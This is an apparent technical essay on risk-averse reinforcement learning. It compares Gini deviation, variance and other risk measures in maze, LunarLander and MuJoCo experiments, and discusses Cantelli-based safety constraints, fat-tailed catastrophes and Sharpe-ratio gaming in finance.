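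Using the same episodes to estimate F and to weight z introduces a small bias. The 2025 comparison removes it by comparing each return only with the other returns in the batch. Luo and colleagues use the quantile formula because they consider the original definition hard to differentiate, but for a policy gradient the definition leads to a simpler result:

∇GD[G] = E[|G − G*| z],

where G* is the return of another independent episode. Each episode's z is weighted by its average distance from the other returns. This weight is not squared, so extreme returns have less influence. If the robot had an accident in the aisle and finished with −95, that trip would count about 22 times as much as a trip down a clear aisle. With variance, it counted 500 times as much.

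### Maze, lander and robot experiments

Luo and colleagues compared their method with the plain mean-variance gradient with double sampling, the method of Tamar and colleagues, block coordinate ascent, and MVPI, the method from *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*. They ran each setting with ten random seeds.

The first test was the maze described earlier, in which the longer route is the safe one. The random square on the short route gives a reward of −15, −1 or 13 with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. When the goal was worth 20, the plain mean-variance gradient and the Gini method both learned to take the longer route. Block coordinate ascent took that route much less often, and the method of Tamar and colleagues did not reach the goal. When the goal was worth 40, the plain mean-variance gradient also failed to reach the goal, while the Gini method still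 succeeded.

The higher goal reward does not change the return variance of the longer route, so the plain method's failure comes from training, not its objective. As with the robot's arrival bonus, a larger goal reward makes the gradient estimate noisier unless the returns are centered, and the paper does not test a centered version. The Gini run also used β = 1.2, which is above the dominance limit. At that value, an agent maximizing the score would refuse a 10% chance of a free gift.

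The paper appears to give conflicting accounts of MVPI when the goal is worth 20. In a discussion that uses β = 0.1 as an example, it says the changed reward kept the agent from reaching the goal, but it doesn't give the β for that run. In the experiments and the appendix, MVPI found the safe route with β = 0.2 and failed only when the goal was worth 40.

The appendix explains the result for β = 0.2. The changed goal reward is about −61, so the longer route gives a return of about −70, which is better than the roughly −95 from wandering until the 100-step limit. With a goal worth 40, the changed goal reward is about −282, so wandering is better. Luo and colleagues also tried β = 0.4 and 0.6. By the same calculation, the agent would not avoid a goal worth 20 at β = 0.1 but would avoid it at 0.4 or 0.6, which may explain the first account.

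The second test was LunarLander, a simulation in which a spacecraft earns a reward of 100 for coming to rest on the ground. Landing on the right half of the ground adds random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 90 to the reward. The Gini agent earned about as much as an agent trained only on the mean, and landed on the left more often. None of the other four methods learned a reasonable policy. Block coordinate ascent learned to land partway through training but later lost the ability. With β = 0.2, MVPI changes the landing reward of 100 to about −1,900, so its agent avoided landing.

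The choice of β makes the comparison with the plain mean-variance gradient uneven. Luo and colleagues tried β = 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for the mean-variance gradient. The noise has a variance of 8,100, so even β = 0.4 penalizes always landing on the right by 3,240. Its Gini deviation is about 51, so β = 0.6 in the Gini run gives a penalty of only about 30. The mean-variance gradient would have needed a β near 0.004 for a similar penalty. The result is good evidence that the Gini deviation is easier to tune, but weak evidence that variance can't work on this task.

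The remaining tests used three robots simulated in MuJoCo, with noisy rewards in part of the space. The Gini agents earned more reward than the agents penalized for return variance and spent less time in the noisy regions. MVPI also learned to avoid these regions. In two further tasks, the noise faded as the robot moved forward, and only the Gini agent clearly tended to move forward.

The Gini method needs a batch of complete episodes for each round of updates: 50 in the maze, 30 in LunarLander and the pendulum task, and 10 for the other two robots. Block coordinate ascent and Tamar and colleagues' method update after every episode, and the neural-network versions of MVPI update after every step. Luo and colleagues need fewer new episodes because they reuse each batch for up to ten updates, reweighting each episode by how likely the new policy is to produce it. They still list the need for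 many episodes as their method's main limitation.

### A comparison of nine measures

The 2025 comparison is a better test of the measures because it uses the same algorithms for all nine. It adds three measures based on medians or other quantiles. One of these is CVaR deviation, the gap between the mean of all returns and the mean of a chosen worst fraction, such as the worst 10%.

In the maze, Luo and colleagues tried four kinds of noise: normal, uniform, fat-tailed, and a custom distribution with outliers. Every measure led to risk-averse policies except variance and semivariance, which had much noisier gradients than the others. The semivariance estimate already uses distances from the mean, so centering alone doesn't solve the problem, and squaring seems to be part of it.

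The standard deviation worked well when the noise was normal or close to it, but less well when the noise was uniform or fat-tailed. In LunarLander, agents trained with Gini deviation, CVaR deviation, MAD or lower semideviation landed on the left more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 60% for agents trained with the standard deviation.

Gini deviation and CVaR deviation were the most consistent across the tasks. MAD and lower semideviation were close behind, although they did worse on HalfCheetah. In these tasks, an agent could avoid the noise while giving up little reward, so the results are better evidence of which penalties are easy to train with than of which measure makes the best trade-off when safety requires giving up a lot of reward.

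## Variance as a measure of exposure to catastrophe

In the experiments described so far, the worst an agent risked was a bad episode, but safety researchers also worry about fires, fatal crashes and bankruptcies. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (Davar, Godin and Garrido, 2024) defines catastrophic risk as risk with very low frequency and very high severity. There is a good argument that a variance penalty protects against such events, but the argument's assumptions often fail when events are this rare and severe.

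### The case for variance

Variance squares deviations, so large losses weigh heavily even when they are unlikely. A loss of L with a small probability p adds pL to the expected loss and about pL² to the variance. If the model of a task includes a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million units of reward, the expected loss rises by 1 and the variance by about a million. An agent that maximizes the mean would give up at most 1 unit of average reward to remove this risk. A variance-penalized agent that subtracts β = 0.001 times the variance from the mean would give up as much as 1,001.

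A low variance also limits the chance of very bad outcomes, whatever the shape of the distribution. For a return with mean J and variance σ², Cantelli's inequality states that

P(G ≤ J − λ) ≤ σ²/(σ² + λ²)

for any λ > 0. To prove it, let D = J − G be the shortfall and add a constant u ≥ 0 to it. Whenever D is at least λ, (D + u)² is at least (λ + u)². The probability of such a shortfall is therefore at most E[(D + u)²]/(λ + u)², which equals (σ² + u²)/(λ + u)². The choice u = σ²/λ makes this as small as possible and gives the bound.

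The probability that the return falls at least ten standard deviations below the mean is at most 1/101, or just under 1%. No tighter bound follows from the mean and variance alone, because some distributions reach this one. *The Variance of Thought* (2026) gives their general form, which has only two outcomes. Here the return is ten standard deviations below the mean with probability 1/101 and a tenth of a standard deviation above it otherwise.

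### A safety constraint based on Cantelli's inequality

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, turn this bound into a training method called Canary. The agent earns rewards but also runs up costs, and its total cost may exceed a limit ℓ in at most a fraction ε of episodes. If μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the total cost, Cantelli's inequality guarantees this whenever μ is below ℓ and

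(1/ε − 1)σ² ≤ (ℓ − μ)².

For ε = 2%, the limit must be at least seven standard deviations above the mean cost. Canary stores the accumulated cost in the state, much as a mean-variance planner stores accumulated reward.

Tangri and Calliess tested the method with ε = 2% on an ant-like robot with a limited battery, a robot that must avoid hazards on its way to a target, and a grid with icy tiles. The table compares it with PPO, which ignores costs, and with a method that limits the average cost in the worst 2% of episodes. The figures come from the second half of training, over 30 runs per task:

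| Task | Method | Chance of exceeding the limit | Runs within 2% | Mean reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| Ant | Worst-2% limit | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| Ant | PPO | 69.4% | 0% | 1,321 |
| Hazards | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| Hazards | Worst-2% limit | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| Hazards | PPO | 51.2% | 0% | 69.0 |
| Icy grid | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| Icy grid | Worst-2% limit | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
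| Icy grid | PPO | 30.8% | 0% | 1.0 |

In theory, the worst-2% limit also guarantees a violation rate of at most 2%, but its estimates are noisy because only the worst 20 episodes in a batch of 1,000 contribute to the estimated tail. Canary estimates the mean and variance from every episode with any cost. Tangri and Calliess prove that the relative noise of Canary's estimates stays bounded as ε shrinks, while that of the worst-2% method's estimates grows without limit. This is the best current evidence for variance as a safety tool, though Canary's reliability came with lower rewards than the worst-2% method earned on all three tasks.

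The same experiments show the danger of assuming a normal distribution when estimating risk from a variance. In the ant task, the limit ended up about 6.1 standard deviations above the mean cost, so by Cantelli's bound the chance of exceeding it is at most 2.6%. A normal distribution would put the chance at roughly one in a billion, which is about two million times too low.

These tasks differ from catastrophes in two ways. A violation rate of 2% is high, and for a rate of one in a million the limit would have to be about 1,000 standard deviations above the mean cost. The tasks also have frequent costs, such as the energy the ant uses at every step, and Canary's advantage depends on them. If the cost is zero until the disaster, almost every episode is uninformative for Canary too.

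### Equal variances and unequal dangers

Cantelli's inequality uses variance to limit the chance of a disaster of a given size, but within that limit, two policies with the same variance can have very different chances of disaster. For example, a coin-flip policy returns 1 or −1 with equal probability. A disaster policy earns 0.001 in every episode, but once in a million episodes it also loses 1,000. Both have a mean return of 0. The variance is 1 for the coin-flip policy and 0.999999 for the disaster policy, so the disaster policy has the higher penalized score for every positive β.

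Most of the other measures of spread from the previous section do worse:

| Measure | Coin-flip policy | Disaster policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 1 |
| Lower semideviation | 0.71 | 1 |
| Mean absolute deviation | 1 | 0.002 |
| Gini deviation | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Average return in the worst 1% of episodes | −1 | −0.1 |
| Average return in the worst millionth of episodes | −1 | −1,000 |

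The Gini deviation is less sensitive to extreme returns, which helped in training but here makes the disaster policy look 500 times safer. Averaging the worst 1% of episodes also favors the disaster policy, because nearly all of those episodes contain no disaster. The disaster policy looks worse only when the average covers less than about the worst 0.1% of episodes.

A variance penalty can even push an agent toward a catastrophe that it would otherwise avoid. Suppose the warehouse robot's corridor passes a battery store, where the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of starting a fire that reduces its return by 2,000. The corridor now has a mean of 4.998 and a variance of 4, while the aisle still has a mean of 6 and a variance of 16. With β = 0, the robot takes the aisle and never risks a fire. With β = 0.1, the aisle scores 4.4 and the corridor about 4.6, so the robot takes the corridor,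 risking a fire to avoid a possible eight-minute delay.

The loss assigned to a fire could be set higher than 2,000, and above about 2,445 the robot goes back to the aisle. But the protection then depends on the loss the designer chooses, and a designer who can choose it does not need the variance penalty. For a rare loss L that is independent of the other rewards, the variance penalty has almost the same effect as raising the loss from L to L(1 + βL). Raising the loss directly gives an objective that is easier to optimize and doesn't punish harmless delays.

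Variance also measures uncertainty about a disaster rather than its severity, so a policy that always crashes has zero variance. Suppose a crash gives a reward of −1,000, avoiding it gives 0, and the agent cannot get the probability of a crash below 60%. With β = 0.01, a 60% chance of crashing scores −600 − 2,400 = −3,000, while a certain crash scores −1,000. The agent would therefore crash on purpose, for the same reason it refused the free gift earlier.

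García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, warn that variance criteria are unsuitable when a policy with a small variance can carry a large risk. They also write that variance does not account for fat tails. This is too strong, because a known rare loss of size L and probability p adds its full pL² to the variance. The problem is that the variance combines that loss with everyday noise in a single number.

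### What 100,000 episodes reveal

The comparison so far assumed that the agent knows the true variances. If it has to estimate them from 100,000 episodes, it will find a variance close to 1 for the coin-flip policy. These are the possible results for the disaster policy:

| Disasters seen | Probability | Estimated mean | Estimated variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90.5% | 0.001 | 0 |
| One | 9.0% | −0.009 | 10 |
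| Two or more | 0.5% | −0.019 or lower | 20 or higher |

The variance estimate is right on average but never close to the true value of 1. About nine times in ten, the disaster policy appears to earn a small profit with no risk. The agent would need about three million episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster. To estimate the variance to within about 10%, it would need about 100 disasters, or 100 million episodes.

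Outside a simulator, the agent would have to cause those disasters to learn from them. García and Fernández make this objection to random exploration, where an agent has to visit a dangerous state before it can label it as dangerous.

*Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) also reports that few researchers had studied extremely rare catastrophes, although many risk-averse methods, including those based on variance, work well with enough data. To address this gap, Davar and colleagues extrapolate from moderately large losses. Their algorithm chooses a high threshold, fits a standard curve (the generalized Pareto distribution) to the amounts by which losses exceed it, and uses the curve to estimate the average of more extreme losses.

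Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, extended this method to neural networks and tested it on a simulated seller of a stock option. The seller has to pay out if the stock rises from 100 to above 140 within 63 trading days, which rare upward jumps make possible. The agent trades the stock to offset this liability. One network learned to minimize the average of the worst 0.1% of losses it had seen, and the other used the fitted curve. The table shows their losses on 100,000 ordinary price paths and on 3,000 paths from the most extreme 0.1%:

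| Loss | Worst losses seen | Fitted curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary paths, mean | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| Ordinary paths, 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| Extreme paths, mean | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Extreme paths, 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |

The two policies look alike on ordinary paths, and a difference of 7.46 on one path in a thousand changes the overall mean by less than 0.01, so an ordinary test would not have shown which policy was safer. Pérez Mendoza and Godin could find out because they had a simulator, with which they needed to generate about three million paths to get 3,000 extreme ones.

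Extrapolation works only if smaller losses indicate something about larger ones. Returns under the disaster policy don't, because every return before the first disaster is 0.001. A designer who knows about the disaster can include it in the model and compute the variance exactly with Sobel's recursion. But the computed variance covers only the randomness in the model, so it leaves out any disaster the model omits.

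### When the variance is infinite or unstable

With a fat tail, larger and larger losses remain possible, and their probabilities fall slowly. In a power law, the probability of a loss greater than x is proportional to x^(−α) for large x, where α is the tail exponent. With α = 3, doubling the size of the loss divides its probability by 8. A smaller α means a fatter tail:

| Tail exponent α | Mean | Variance | Mean squared error of the estimated variance |
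| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 4 | Finite | Finite | Finite |
| Above 2, up to 4 | Finite | Finite | Infinite |
| Above 1, up to 2 | Finite | Infinite | – |
| 1 or below | Infinite | – | – |

The last column depends on the fourth power of the loss because the variance is an average of squares, and calculating its estimation error means squaring them again.

Mandelbrot (1963), in *The Variation of Certain Speculative Prices*, proposed modeling price changes with a fat-tailed family of distributions instead of the normal distribution. The distributions he used have exponents between 1 and 2, so their variance is infinite, and the largest of many price changes makes up an appreciable share of the total. A finite sample still has a finite variance, but Fama, discussing Mandelbrot's model, concluded that the sample variance is probably meaningless as a measure of spread.

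Taleb (2020) argues in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that even when the variance is finite, analysts cannot know it with acceptable precision, because squared losses have a fatter tail than the losses themselves. With α = 3, the typical error of the estimate falls with the cube root of the sample size instead of the square root, so cutting the error to a tenth takes 1,000 times as much data instead of 100 times. Most samples also give an estimate that is too low, because they lack the rare losses that contribute much of the variance.

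Taleb's conclusion that variance is unusable in general is reasonable for large losses with fat tails, but it goes too far for a machine whose errors are small and frequent. When tails are fat, past disasters are a poor guide to the size of the next one. Losses above a high level K average 1.5K when the tail exponent α is 3, and 3K when α is 1.5. A flood barrier built only to the height of the highest flood on record would fail in the next record flood.

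Extreme-value methods also have difficulty here. The formula that Pérez Mendoza and Godin use to fit the tail assumes a finite variance, and it always returns an exponent above 2. If the true exponent is 2 or below, the fitted tail will be too thin.

In many reinforcement learning tasks, the designer limits the rewards, and a return that lies between fixed limits always has a finite variance. But the variance can then depend mainly on where the designer sets the limit. If losses follow a power law with α = 1.5, raising the limit on losses 100-fold makes the variance about 10 times larger. If a single catastrophe has a fixed probability, multiplying its assumed loss by 10 multiplies its contribution to the variance by 100. Squaring the loss therefore magnifies any error in the designer's guess about how bad a fire or a death would be.

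### Losses that later gains cannot offset

It makes sense to treat the coin-flip policy and the disaster policy as equally risky if an investor runs one of them a million times and cares only about the total. Both totals have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1,000. The disaster policy gains 1,000 if no disaster happens (37% probability), breaks even after one disaster (37%), and loses 1,000 after two (18%). The coin-flip policy has a similar range of totals.

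If the first disaster destroys the investor's firm, the disaster policy has a 63% chance of ending the firm within a million episodes, while the coin-flip policy never has a disaster. The variance of a single episode is the same as before, so it does not show whether losses add up over time or a single loss ends the firm.

García and Fernández describe the same problem for robots. Some safety methods assume that the agent can reach any state from any other, but a crashed helicopter cannot recover on its own. This can be easy to miss during training because a simulator puts the helicopter back in the air for the next episode.

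A designer can represent a crash as a state that the agent never leaves and where it earns no reward. The loss of future reward then affects both the mean and the variance, but discounting limits the size of that loss. If the agent earns 1 per step and γ = 0.99, its discounted future reward is worth 100, so a fatal crash counts the same as any other loss of 100. The designer still has to add a separate penalty for harm to the machine or to people.

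### Selling insurance against disasters

Investors have long used variance-based scores to judge fund managers, which has shown what happens when people optimize those scores. Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002) showed in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* that a manager with no skill can get the highest possible Sharpe ratio by giving up the highest gains and selling insurance against rare disasters.

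They derive this for a market in which investors can buy insurance against any outcome. Let pᵢ be the probability of outcome i and qᵢ the price of insurance that pays 1 if it happens, ignoring interest. The best portfolio earns

m + c(1 − qᵢ/pᵢ)

in outcome i, where m is its average profit and c is a positive constant. Insurance against a crash usually costs much more than its average payout, so qᵢ/pᵢ is high in a crash and the portfolio has its largest losses there. In return, it earns small, steady profits the rest of the time.

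In one example, a stock index has an expected return of 15% a year, a volatility of 15% and a Sharpe ratio of 0.631, with interest at 5%. Trading options on the index can raise the ratio to at most 0.748. A manager can reach 0.743 with just two kinds of option. For each unit of the index held, the manager sells 0.77 options that pay out if the index rises more than 12%, and 2.58 options that pay out if it falls more than 12%. Once the index has fallen 12%, the portfolio loses 3.58 times as much from each further fall as the index alone would. A fall of about 37% wipes out the portfolio. In the model, the chance of such a fall is about 4 in 100,000 per year, but it would be higher with fat tails.

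A mean-variance agent can create the same pattern of returns by trading, without options. The best committed plan in continuous time also caps gains and leaves a long tail of losses. For that plan, the formula √(e^k − 1) gives the same maximum of 0.748, with k = (0.10/0.15)² ≈ 0.44.

Goetzmann and colleagues also find that a manager whose average profit so far is negative can raise the ratio for the whole period by borrowing heavily, much as the committed mean-variance investor does after losses. Pérez Mendoza and Godin had to limit the size of their agent's positions because it could otherwise learn to keep raising its stakes to recover its losses.

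Goetzmann and colleagues describe a Dallas hedge fund that claimed the highest Sharpe ratio in its industry in 1998. Its strategy appears to have included selling insurance against falls in US stock indexes. The Art Institute of Chicago, one of its investors, lost nearly 43 million dollars. Taleb reports that, across hedge funds, Sharpe ratios before the 2008 crisis did not predict performance during it. If anything, a high ratio weakly predicted larger losses.

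*Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (2007) shows that such gaming can greatly affect popular measures even when trading is expensive. It proposes a replacement that resembles an average of power utility over the fund's history. Power utility can penalize near-total losses very heavily, but only if they appear in that history.

Like a seller of this kind of insurance, an agent outside a financial market can accept a small chance of a large loss in exchange for a small, regular gain. Suppose the warehouse robot can skip its brake test, which saves half a minute per trip but causes an accident once in 100,000 trips, reducing that trip's return by 10,000. Skipping the test raises the mean return by 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so an agent that maximizes the mean would skip it even with a perfect model. Skipping also adds 1,000 to the variance, which is a penalty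 of 10 at β = 0.01. This exceeds the gain of 0.4, so a variance-penalized agent with the same model would keep the test.

An agent that learns from 10,000 trips has a 90% chance of seeing no accident. If it sees none, skipping the test appears to gain 0.5 per trip with no downside. If the test takes a different amount of time on each trip, skipping it also lowers the measured variance, so the penalty now encourages the agent to skip it.

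An optimizer that compares many policies will favor those with high measured scores, including policies whose risks have not yet appeared in the data. The more policies it compares, the more likely it is to select one whose risks are still hidden. This can happen without the agent intending any deception.

### What finance has and safety problems often lack

Variance works better in ordinary investing because several features of finance limit the damage:

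| Feature | Diversified investing | Catastrophe avoidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diversification | Each holding is a small part of the total | Copies of one system can share a flaw |
| Repetition | Later gains can offset a loss | One loss can end everything |
| Price of risk | Markets quote one | The designer has to choose one |
| Data | Decades of prices, with losses of many sizes | Few disasters or none |
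| Largest loss | The amount invested, without borrowing | Often no clear limit |

Diversification greatly reduces exposure to disaster when failures are independent. If an investor splits one stake over 10,000 independent copies of the disaster policy, a single disaster reduces the return by 0.1 instead of 1,000, and the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.01. But 10,000 robots that run the same software may all fail in the same situation. In that case, they are no more diversified than the sixty railway securities in Markowitz's example, and the full loss of 1,000 is possible again.

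Market prices help investors judge a risk because they show how much other people would charge to take it on. An investor can compare a strategy's expected profit with the cost of insuring it, or with the profit available elsewhere at the same variance. Nobody quotes such a price for a death or for the loss of control over a system, so the designer must choose both the negative reward for the event and the variance penalty β. The agent's behavior can depend heavily on these guesses.

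These differences have exceptions. A fund that borrows heavily or sells crash insurance has most of the problems in the right-hand column, and Taleb reports that none of the 40,000 securities he examined had thin tails. Some safety problems, including Canary's battery task, also resemble ordinary investing. Energy use and mechanical wear build up in small amounts, produce data in every episode and rarely end the task at once.

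For real catastrophes, critics of variance usually propose hard constraints or measures based only on the worst outcomes. García and Fernández survey several options, including planning for the worst case, limiting the chance of reaching an error state, and allowing only policies that keep a high chance of being able to return to the starting state. Planning for the worst case can make an agent so pessimistic that it never reaches its goal. Limiting the chance of an error requires an estimate of that chance, which for a rare event is as hard to get as the variance. A rule that keeps the warehouse robot away from the battery store doesn't require estimating how likely a fire is or how much damage it would do, but someone has to know in advance that the store is dangerous.
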